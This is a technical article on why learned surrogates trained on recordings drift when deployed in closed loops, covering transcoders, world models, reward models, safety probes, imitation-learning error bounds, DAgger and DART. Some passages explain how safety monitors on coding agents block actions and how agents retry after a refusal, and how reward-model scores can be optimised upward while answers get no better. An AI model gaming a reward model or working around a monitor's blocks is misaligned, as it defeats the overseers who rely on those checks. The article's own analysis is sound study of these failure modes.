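# Open-loop training and closed-loop deployment of learned surrogates in AI alignment

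## What a surrogate is and how its loop closes

In machine learning, a surrogate is a learned model that stands in for something harder to use or inspect. AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, relies on several kinds of surrogate. Nobody can read the internal arithmetic of a large language model directly, so researchers train a more legible copy of some of its parts. Tests on a physical robot are slow and sometimes dangerous, so a model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show can replace some of them. Other surrogates predict which of two answers a person would prefer, or flag requests that look like the start of a cyberattack.

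Most of these models learn from recordings. Developers run a fixed system, the *source system*, and save its states, which may be activations inside a network, camera frames or written answers. Each saved state has a *target*, the output the surrogate should learn to give for it. In this *open-loop training*, the surrogate's outputs cannot change the state it sees next, because the states are already recorded. In *closed-loop deployment*, its outputs help determine its later inputs. A small error can then lead to a state that no recording contained, where the next error may well be larger.

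Let $d_0$ be the distribution of recorded states, $g(s)$ the target for state $s$, $f$ the surrogate and $\ell$ a loss that penalises wrong outputs. Training minimises $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}[\ell(f(s),g(s))]$. The loss in use is the same average taken over $d_f$, the distribution of states the surrogate meets in use, which depends on $f$. A low training loss guarantees a low loss in use only if $d_f$ stays close to $d_0$. A change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct output for each input the same is called a *covariate shift*.

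### Open and closed loops in engineering

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, calls a system closed-loop when its parts influence one another in a cycle, and open-loop when that cycle is broken. A boiler on a timer runs open-loop because it burns for a set time whatever the temperature of the house. Adding a thermostat closes the loop because the temperature then controls the boiler. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly defines an open-loop controller as one that acts without measuring the outcome. Engineers mostly close loops on purpose, so that they can use measurements of the real outcome to correct errors. A surrogate's loop often feeds back the surrogate's own output instead, including its errors, without checking it against the truth.

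A closer relative is system identification, the branch of engineering that fits models to measurements of a machine. Suppose a network $\mathcal{N}$ has to predict a machine's next output from its current output $y_k$ and a control signal $u_k$. Series-parallel training gives the network the measured output, so that $\hat{y}_{k+1}=\mathcal{N}(y_k,u_k)$, while parallel training gives it its own previous prediction, so that $\hat{y}_{k+1}=\mathcal{N}(\hat{y}_k,u_k)$. The usual argument for series-parallel training, which MathWorks' *Design Time Series NARX Feedback Neural Networks* repeats, is that the true output is available during training. After this open-loop training, the user prepares the network for closed-loop deployment by calling `closeloop`, which replaces the measurements with the network's own predictions, as MathWorks' *Multistep Neural Network Prediction* documents.

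Switching from measurements in training to its own predictions in deployment can make a surrogate much less accurate. In *Comparison of neural network training strategies for the simulation of dynamical systems*, Strasser, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) trained five network architectures on data from a pneumatic valve and an industrial robot. They trained each network both on measurements and on its own predictions (parallel training), then tested it running on its own predictions. Parallel training gave the lower error in all ten comparisons, by a factor of between 1.7 and 5.5. On the valve, where test runs were seven times as long as training runs, one recurrent network had a normalised error of 1.53 after training on measurements and 0.28 after parallel training. On the robot, every network trained on measurements did worse than a plain linear model. Exposure to its own errors may not explain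 all of a network's improvement, because parallel training also optimises the whole chain of predictions at once. Valves have only a few measured outputs, so these results don't show how large the gap would be inside a language model.

The literature on world models often uses "open-loop" in what looks like the opposite sense. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call a prediction open-loop when the model feeds its outputs back to itself and receives no new observations. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) follows the same convention. Such a run gets no feedback from the world, but it still has a loop through the model. Drift depends on that loop, so a loop counts as closed here whenever the surrogate's outputs reach its later inputs, whether or not the real world takes part.

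Research on self-driving cars draws the same distinction. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an open-loop test as one that scores a driving model on the states of a human expert, and a closed-loop test as one that scores it on the states that the model itself brings about. Because the model's actions in an open-loop test don't affect what it sees next, the test cannot measure accumulating errors, a limit that *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses. The errors of a policy cloned from human driving compound once it leaves the driver's states, in the worst case with the square of the number of steps. *LaWanle* (2026) describes a benchmark that falls between the two kinds of test, the second version of NAVSIM, which adds views rendered in advance from near the human driver's path. These show the model slightly unfamiliar scenes, but never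 one that its own plan produced.

### Four surrogates

A *replacement model* is a language model in which interpretable networks replace some of the original components. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (roughly word pieces) and represent each token as a long list of numbers. This list, called the *residual stream*, passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately.

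MLPs are hard to interpret, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained *transcoders*, sparse networks that reproduce the MLPs' output from the residual stream. Only about a hundred of a transcoder's units are active on any token, and many of them correspond to a concept a person can name. The source system is the original language model, and the target is the output of its MLPs. The transcoder's output goes first to the next layer, and researchers use the result of the whole run to trace how the model reached an answer.

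A *world model* predicts what an environment will do next from its current state and an action. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to robot recordings. The source system is the recorded robot and its surroundings, and the target is the next set of camera images. A robot policy uses the predicted images to choose its next movement, and developers use the resulting eight-second episodes to rank policies and look for unsafe behaviour without endangering anyone. The rankings agreed well with those from more than 1,600 trials on real robots, but the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones.

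A *reward model* predicts human preference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had people pick the best of four continuations and fitted a scoring model to their choices. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the now standard version, in which a language model writes two answers to a prompt and a person chooses one. The reward model learns a score $R$ such that the probability of preferring answer $a_1$ to $a_0$ is $\sigma(R(a_1)-R(a_0))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The source system is the language model before reinforcement learning, and the target is the human choice. A training algorithm uses the score to adjust the language model.

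A *monitor* watches another system for bad behaviour. The monitors in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) are *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They add almost no computation because the model produces these activations anyway. The source system is the language model reading a collection of recorded prompts, and the target is a label, in this case whether the prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. If the probe's output is above a threshold, the serving software can run a countermeasure instead of letting the model continue. Google has put such probes into its public Gemini products.

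### Three ways the inputs can shift

In *state feedback*, the most literal kind of loop, the surrogate's output becomes part of its own next input or of the next surrogate's. The model in *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) receives the real scene once, at the start, and generates every later frame from its own internal state and the list of actions, so any error in that state is still present when it computes the next frame. In a replacement model, the feedback runs from layer to layer. Each transcoder adds its reconstruction to the residual stream, and the transcoders above read that stream. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders only on activations from the original model, and they note that running the replacement model feeds the transcoders "off-distribution" inputs. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched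 the original's on half of a set of test prompts from which they had removed the easy cases. To study a single prompt, they add the recorded errors back in, which makes the outputs match exactly.

A single pass through a transformer contains no feedback loop, since no signal returns to a layer it has left. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which applies control theory to automated decisions, classes a chain in which each component's output is the next one's input as a series connection, which is open-loop. But errors can still compound across layers as they do across time steps elsewhere, because each transcoder learned from states of the original model and then receives states that other transcoders have altered. When the replacement model generates text, there is also a feedback loop, because each new token becomes part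 of the input to the next pass.

Language models can also drift this way through plain text. The system in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) summarised passages, then summarised the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At the higher levels, its training inputs came from a different model, so its own summaries differed from the inputs it had learned from, increasingly so towards the top. The developers did not measure the effect systematically, but they found that extra training on the lowest level tended to improve the summaries one level up.

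In *optimisation feedback*, the surrogate's inputs come from another system that is being changed to score well on the surrogate. The surrogate's own output never enters its input. A reward model's score, for example, is a single number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the language model. The adjusted model then writes different answers, which the reward model has to judge. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the reward model is in general the best available fit to the current answers only at the first update. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, calls this the "alignment analogue of covariate shift". Unlike ordinary drift, this shift has a direction, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. Past some point, the score can keep rising while people like the answers no better.

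Finally, inputs shift when the source system receives an *update*. If a developer fine-tunes a language model, a probe trained on the old version's activations now receives the new version's. The probe didn't cause this shift, so there is no loop. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes this distinction using a program that predicts car crashes. If the program was trained on summer data, snow would shift its inputs whether or not anyone used it, but the program changes its own data when its warnings lead drivers to avoid collisions. An update can also change the right answers, because the same activations may mean something else in the new version. Krueger and colleagues call this concept shift, which is separate from covariate shift.

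Shifts from inside and outside often arrive together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data distribution at round $t$, after deployment of a model with parameters $\theta$, as

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the part that responds to the model, $P_t$ is the part that changes on its own, and $\alpha_t$ is the weight on $P_t$. At $\alpha_t=1$ there is no loop, and retraining on fresh recordings corrects the surrogate until the world next changes. At lower values, each retraining changes the model, which changes the data again. Lee and Zrnic prove that repeated retraining can keep up with a slowly moving solution if the data respond weakly enough to the model, namely if $\epsilon<\mu/((1-\alpha_{\min})\beta)$. Here $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond, $\mu$ how sharply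 the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ how much the loss gradient changes when the data change, while $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest of the weights $\alpha_t$. Neural networks rarely have the strongly convex losses that the theorem assumes, so for surrogates in alignment it explains why a loop makes retraining harder but does not guarantee that retraining will keep up.

### Hard cases

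A probe that only writes its scores to a log does not close a loop, because the model would behave identically without it. The probe's inputs may still shift for unrelated reasons. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and users bring long documents whether or not a probe is running. Retraining the probe on new traffic does not create a loop either, provided its scores don't affect which examples enter the training set. Pagan and colleagues class that case as an open-loop system with memory. But if engineers read the log and retrain the language model because of it, they close the loop, though slowly.

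If the probe's alarm triggers a retry, it changes what the watched system does next, which becomes the monitor's next input. This is state feedback through an intermediary. Coding agents already work this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that screens each action the agent proposes. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. The classifier in Cursor, a rival tool, sends the agent an explanation with the refusal. The retries may well be safer, as both companies intend, but if a monitor's training data came from unmonitored agents, that data contains no examples of what an agent does after a refusal. Anthropic's design also limits how many times the loop can repeat. The Decoder reported when the mode was new that control returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

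A reward model that ranks finished answers once does not create a loop. Suppose a language model writes a hundred answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The ranking doesn't change the language model, so the scored answers come from the same distribution as before. Picking the highest-scoring answer still favours overrated answers, as training does, but it doesn't affect which answers are written later. If all the answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high by about $1.5\sigma$ on average with ten answers and $2.5\sigma$ with a hundred. A loop forms once the winners serve as training data for the next version of the language model, or once the conversation continues from the winning answer and the reward model ranks the next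 batch.

The type of loop therefore depends on how the network is used. The same probe can be used for logging, for triggering retries or for supplying a training penalty, and only the penalty is optimisation feedback.

The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps, tokens or layers through which a surrogate can carry errors forward. A reward model has no such count, so the usual substitute is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the language model before and after training, which measures how differently the two versions spread probability over possible answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses this divergence as the axis along which over-optimisation grows. It is only loosely analogous to a horizon, because two training runs can reach the same divergence with quite different answers.

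| Surrogate | Source system | Target | Type of loop | What plays the part of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | The original language model | Output of the MLP layers | State feedback, directly from layer to layer | Number of replaced layers, and of tokens if it writes text |
| World model | The recorded environment | Next state, such as the next camera images | State feedback, directly from step to step; also optimisation feedback if a policy trains inside it | Steps since the last real observation |
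| Reward model | The language model before reinforcement learning | Human preference between answers | Optimisation feedback, through the language model in training | KL divergence from the starting model |
| Monitor | The watched model on recorded inputs | A label, such as harmful or harmless | None if it only logs; state feedback if alarms change what happens next; optimisation feedback if a model trains against its score | Retries after an alarm, or the amount of training against the score |

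## Why small errors grow when a learner visits its own states

*Imitation learning* trains a program to do a task by copying an *expert*, which may be a person or another program. The program learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. The policy is a surrogate whose source system is the expert at work and whose target is the expert's actions. It runs in a closed loop because its actions affect the states it sees next, as when a car steers left and then sees a different piece of road. Roboticists encountered drift in imitation learning early, and much of the theory that explains it comes from their work.

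### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats the recorded states and actions as ordinary labelled examples and fits a policy to them. An early example is the road-following network in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), which first learned from simulated pictures of roads. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training it on a person's driving instead. The network took 30-by-32-pixel images from a camera on a converted Chevrolet van and produced a steering direction for each, using only five hidden units. While the person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the network trained on the current image, with the person's steering as the correct answer. After about five minutes it could drive the same road, including stretches it had not seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

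Pomerleau saw that a network trained only to copy a competent driver would have no examples of steering back from the edge of the road, because such a driver stays in the middle. The network would sometimes stray and receive images unlike any in its training. Pomerleau therefore shifted every image sideways in software, by up to seven steps of 25 centimetres each way, and corrected the steering direction for each new position. This gave 14 extra examples per image. The method works because the geometry of a road is simple enough for a programmer to compute both what the camera would have shown and what the driver should have done, neither of which can be computed in most tasks.

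### The quadratic bound

To say how much a cloned policy can lose, let $\pi^*$ be the expert, $\pi$ the learned policy and $H$ the number of steps in the task. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has chosen all the earlier actions, and let $C_\pi(s)$ be the expected cost of the action $\pi$ takes in state $s$. The total cost is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\left[C_\pi(s)\right].$$

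This cost depends on the learner's own states, whereas behaviour cloning makes the error small on the expert's.

Ross and Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), proved that the extra cost can grow with the square of the horizon. In the simplest version of their argument the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner takes a different one with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the expert's states. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Nothing limits how badly the learner does after its first mistake, because from then on it may be in states that the training data never covered. The proof therefore charges it the full cost of 1 for every step from the first mistake to the end. The result is

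$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+H^2\varepsilon .$$

Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, write out the proof line by line, and it is short. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the learner's error rate on the states the expert reaches at step $t$, so that $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in one of the expert's states and has paid the same cost. Two facts follow. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $i$ is at most $\varepsilon_i$. And at step $t$ the learner can pay more than the expert only if it has made a mistake by then, in which case it pays at most 1 more. Adding up over the steps gives

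$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr(\text{a mistake by step }t)\le\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i\le H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\varepsilon_i=H^2\varepsilon .$$

Suppose a learner errs once in a thousand of the expert's states, so $\varepsilon=0.001$, and the task has $H=100$ steps. If each error added one unit of cost and had no further effect, the expected extra cost would be $H\varepsilon=0.1$. Under the bound, the extra cost could be as high as $H^2\varepsilon=10$, a hundred times as much. Better copying lowers the bound, but the learner would have to err only once in a hundred thousand states to bring it down to 0.1.

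A road with one fork shows that the bound is tight. The expert takes the left branch at the first step and incurs no loss. The right branch adds a loss of 1 at every step, including the first, and never rejoins the left. Suppose the learner goes right with probability $H\varepsilon=0.1$ and copies the expert perfectly everywhere else. Its error rate averaged over the expert's 100 steps is 0.001, but one run in ten has a loss of 100, so the expected extra loss is exactly 10. All of the learner's error falls on the first step, where it does the most damage. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the expected loss is about half as large. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), notes from a lecture by Bagnell, gives it as $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$, or just under 5 here.

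The same growth appears in plain sequence prediction, without any costs or branches. Suppose every symbol in a string equals the one before it, and a program copies the previous symbol but flips it with probability $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If the program always receives the correct previous symbol, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per hundred symbols. If it reads its own output instead, it repeats a flipped symbol until another flip undoes it, and the expected number of mistakes rises to about 4.7. This matches a formula by Kääriäinen that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) quote in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

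Tasks without a fixed end have an *effective horizon* of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) extends the quadratic bound to this case. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives another fork, where the expert picks the better branch 90% of the time and the clone 85%. When $\gamma=0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 and the fork accounts for only a hundredth of the expert's weighted time, so the two policies' action probabilities differ by 0.0005 on average. The clone still earns 9.9 fewer units of reward than the expert, which earns 79.2.

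### How much the premises matter

One factor of $H$ in the squared term comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other comes from the number of remaining steps at which that mistake can add loss. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) removes the second factor by counting loss only at the last step, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. The bound then falls to $H\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 in the example. This is less of an improvement than it seems, because the maximum loss per run also falls, from 100 to 1, and the bound is about a tenth of the maximum in both cases.

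Ross and Bagnell's fork is also weaker evidence against behaviour cloning than it looks. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that a clone trained on a single run of the expert would copy the expert perfectly there. A low error rate does not guarantee good performance in this example, but a sensible learner would make no errors at all. Rajaraman and colleagues then constructed harder tasks with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, in which any learner given $N$ runs of the expert loses on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$, because it has no information about the states it has never visited. Behaviour cloning achieves that rate when the expert is deterministic. The quadratic growth is therefore a property of the hardest tasks, and fitting the recordings better cannot remove it. A learner that knows exactly how the world responds to each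 action can do better, with growth of $H^{3/2}$ or less.

Real tasks may be much easier than the worst case, but some are harder because the penalty at a single step can exceed the limit this theory assumes. Under some conditions, measuring the training error by log loss can make the bound independent of the horizon. In some continuous-control problems, however, errors grow exponentially.

### A recursion for the size of an error

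The quadratic bound counts mistakes, but many surrogates are never exactly right. A steering angle or a predicted image is slightly off at every step, and what matters is whether the deviation shrinks or grows as the loop carries it forward. Let $E_t$ be the distance from the expert's path after $t$ steps, starting from $E_0=0$, and suppose that

$$E_{t+1}=a\,E_t+0.01 .$$

Each step adds a fresh error of 0.01 and multiplies the old deviation by $a$.

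| Steps | $a=0.9$ | $a=1$ | $a=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

At $a=0.9$, a tenth of the existing deviation disappears at every step, so the total levels off at $0.01/(1-0.9)=0.1$, however long the run. At $a=1$, none of it disappears, and the deviation grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the loss at each step equals the current deviation, the total loss then grows with the square of the horizon, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound. At $a=1.1$, the deviation grows exponentially. The new error added at each step is the same in all three cases, so a test that measures only one-step error can't distinguish them, and even a ten-step test would give little indication of the later difference between 0.1 and 1,378.

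The recursion keeps the fresh error constant, which is generous to the learner. Covariate shift should make it larger as the learner moves away from familiar states. If the fresh error is $0.01+kE_t$, the recursion becomes

$$E_{t+1}=(a+k)\,E_t+0.01 .$$

A system with $a=0.9$ damps errors on its own, but it behaves like the explosive one once $k$ reaches 0.2. Open-loop training gives almost no information about $k$, because the recordings contain only states where the deviation is close to zero. More recordings of the same kind reduce the 0.01 but leave $k$ nearly unchanged.

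### DAgger

If a learner fails because it never trained on the states it visits, the natural remedy is to let it visit them during training. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper already included such a method, *forward training*, which fits a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert's first action. That policy then takes the first step, the expert takes over at step 2, and a second policy learns from what the expert does there. The process repeats for each later step. Each policy trains on the kind of states it will encounter in use, so later policies can learn to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. But a task of 10,000 steps needs 10,000 policies, trained one after another.

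DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, gets the same benefit with a single policy. Ross and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs of state and action to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
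5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

The expert's answers in step 3 are used only as labels. The learner steers the car, even when the expert would have turned the other way. In one variant, the expert drives at random times during the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

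The guarantee for DAgger depends on how much one wrong action costs if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total remaining cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert. The *recoverability* parameter $u$ is a number such that

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))\le u$$

for every action in every state the learner reaches. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a flat field with one on a mountain ridge. Both may misstep equally often, but $u$ is small on the field and very large on the ridge.

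Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at a rate $\varepsilon$ on *its own* states, and each disagreement adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Over $H$ steps, the policy's extra cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$. The proof compares runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task. Lengthening the learner's part by one step changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, so summing over the $H$ steps gives the bound. With $H=100$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $u=3$, the extra cost is at most 0.3. On the forked road, $u$ is 100 because no action leads back from the wrong branch, and the bound returns to 10. DAgger can't beat Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound on their hardest tasks either, since that bound holds even for a learner that can query the expert while it acts.

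What remains is to show that DAgger finds a policy with a low error on its own states. This is less obvious than it sounds, because each new policy changes the states again. Ross and colleagues borrow a result from *online learning*, in which a program has to choose before it sees each new batch of data. Refitting to all the data so far is a "no-regret" strategy for strongly convex losses: over many rounds, its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Call the loss of that best policy $\varepsilon_N$. If the average over the rounds is close to $\varepsilon_N$, at least one of the policies must do about that well on the states it produced itself. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, some policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence therefore satisfies

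$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uH\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ covers the states of every policy in the sequence, including the bad early ones, so it differs from the error rate in the bound for cloning. A small model may be unable to give the right answer in all of these states. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) explains that either training produces a policy that tracks the expert, or the combined data become too hard to fit. The proof also assumes convex losses, which neural networks lack, but Bagnell reports that DAgger works well in practice without them.

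### Tests of DAgger

The best-known test uses the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering, and each method fitted a linear controller to a downsized image of the screen. The cloned controller fell off the track three or four times per lap on average, by Bagnell's account, and more laps of expert driving didn't help because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell after five rounds of about one lap each, and never after fifteen. Since the same linear model succeeded with DAgger, the clone failed because of the states in its data, and a larger network would not have been the obvious fix.

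Ross and colleagues could also see a gap in the training data in their second test, on Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario pressed against one. The clone sometimes ended up in that position and stayed there. DAgger added the position to the training set, together with the way out. Its best version, which let the expert take over some of the time in early rounds, travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of 4,200 to 4,300. The version without takeovers averaged slightly less, 2,980, possibly because its early data held too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

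The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where a program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. A program that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct one supplied in training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Early mistakes compounded little because the words averaged only about eight letters and the program's guesses didn't affect the images of later letters.

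### What DAgger asks of the expert

DAgger needs an expert that can say what it would do in states the learner has reached. The planner in the Mario test could do this throughout the experiment. This is harder for people, who have to say how they would steer while the car does not respond to them. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) calls the work tedious. It adds that a half-trained robot may endanger itself or its surroundings while it collects states, and that retraining after every round takes a lot of computation.

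The expert's answers must also be worth copying. The Mario planner had full access to the game's internal state, so its advice was nearly optimal even in positions it would never have entered. A human driver who has never skidded, however, may give poor advice about a skid. And in some states no action is good, so the expert's answer can't teach the learner how to recover.

Surrogates in alignment meet these two conditions to very different degrees. A language model's MLP computes an output for any residual stream, including one distorted by a transcoder, and these queries take almost no compute. But the MLP was never trained to correct the distortion, so copying its output exactly may pass the error on. For a world model, the expert is the real environment, and nobody can place a real robot in a scene that exists only in the model's blurred predictions. Language models trained on human text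 have a similar problem. Once a model has written half a sentence of its own, the original text no longer contains the right next word, but *scheduled sampling*, a training method related to DAgger, still uses the original text's next word as the target.

### Noise during demonstrations

A less demanding approach keeps the expert at the controls and adds random noise to them during the demonstration. When the noise pushes the robot off course, the expert has to bring it back, so the recordings include examples of recovery. The training is still open-loop. Pomerleau's shifted images served a similar purpose in software, but here the expert supplies the correction in a state the robot actually reached.

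The difficulty is choosing the noise. It should resemble the mistakes of the finished policy, which does not exist until after the data have been collected. DART, the method that Laskey and colleagues propose, gets round this in stages. It trains a preliminary policy on a first batch of demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the expert's. For normally distributed noise, the best-fitting covariance matrix is the average

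$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top},$$

so the noise is largest in the directions where the policy errs most. The developer then scales $\hat\Sigma$ up or down to match the error expected of the final policy, and collects the next batch with that noise.

On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did as well as DAgger. On the hardest, a humanoid with 17 control signals, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. Noise of equal size in every direction worked badly, so fitting the noise matters. Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other groceries, with 40 demonstrations per person for each method. The robot succeeded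 in 49% of trials after behaviour cloning and in 79% after DART. Doubling the noise reduced DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because people found it harder to demonstrate well.

The theory behind DART is weaker than these results. Laskey and colleagues bound the effect of covariate shift by $H\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the learner's runs and the expert's noisy runs, and prove that adding noise reduces $D$. But without noise, $D is infinite whenever the learner disagrees with a deterministic expert, so any amount of normally distributed noise reduces it, even far too much. They also note that noise gives no advantage if the learner can represent the expert exactly and has enough data.

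*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses when noise helps in continuous control, using a training set that is half clean demonstrations and half noisy ones. The learner's largest deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times its largest error on that mixture, and the constant does not grow with the horizon. In the recursion, this corresponds to keeping $a+k$ below 1. The clean demonstrations keep the fresh error small on the expert's path, and the noisy ones give the learner examples of what to do near it.

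## What decides how fast errors grow

The quadratic bound assumes almost nothing about the learner beyond its error rate on the expert's states. Theorems that assume more give results ranging from errors that don't grow with the horizon to errors that multiply by a constant factor at every step. The result depends mostly on whether the learner can represent the expert exactly, whether it uses the same parameters at every step, and whether its outputs are discrete choices or continuous values.

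### When the horizon drops out

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied behaviour cloning with the log loss, the standard loss for training language models. It charges the learner $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for each recorded action $a$. Over a whole run, the charges add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of all the recorded actions together, so training selects the policy under which the recorded runs are most likely. The theory measures error on whole runs too, by the *squared Hellinger distance* between the expert's distribution over runs, $P$, and the learner's, $Q$:

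$$h^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2 .$$

The sum covers every possible run $\tau$. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if no run is possible under both.

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class $\Pi$ of policies that contains the expert, the expert is deterministic, and the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$. After $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

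$$4R\,h^2(P,Q)\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the horizon. With a thousand candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the learner loses at most 8.5% of $R$, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

The older analysis makes two pessimistic assumptions. Suppose a clone makes mistakes in one run in ten on a task of $H = 100$ steps. Its error rate per step could be anywhere from 0.001, if each bad run contains a single mistake, to 0.1, if every step of a bad run is wrong. The older analysis allows for a rate of 0.1 and then multiplies it by $H$, as if each mistake had ruined a different run. Foster and colleagues count the bad runs directly. A bad run loses at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most $0.1R$. Covariate shift does not increase the number of bad runs. The expert and the clone are in the same states until they first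 disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same on the clone's runs as on the expert's.

The size of $\Pi$ can still hide a dependence on $H$. If one network serves every step, $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with the length of the run. If every step has its own parameters, the learner has $H$ separate rules to choose, and $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. Writing $\Pi_t$ for the rules available at step $t$, the bounds on lost reward for a deterministic expert are, up to constants:

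| Reward | Parameters shared across steps | Separate parameters at each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most $R$ in total | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $HR\log(\max_t\lvert\Pi_t\rvert)/n$ |
| Up to 1 per step, so $R=H$ | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log(\max_t\lvert\Pi_t\rvert)/n$ |

Rajaraman and colleagues' hardest tasks fall in the bottom right cell, so their lower bound is consistent with this theorem. In the bottom left cell, the lost reward and the reward at stake grow with $H$ at the same rate, so the fraction lost stays the same.

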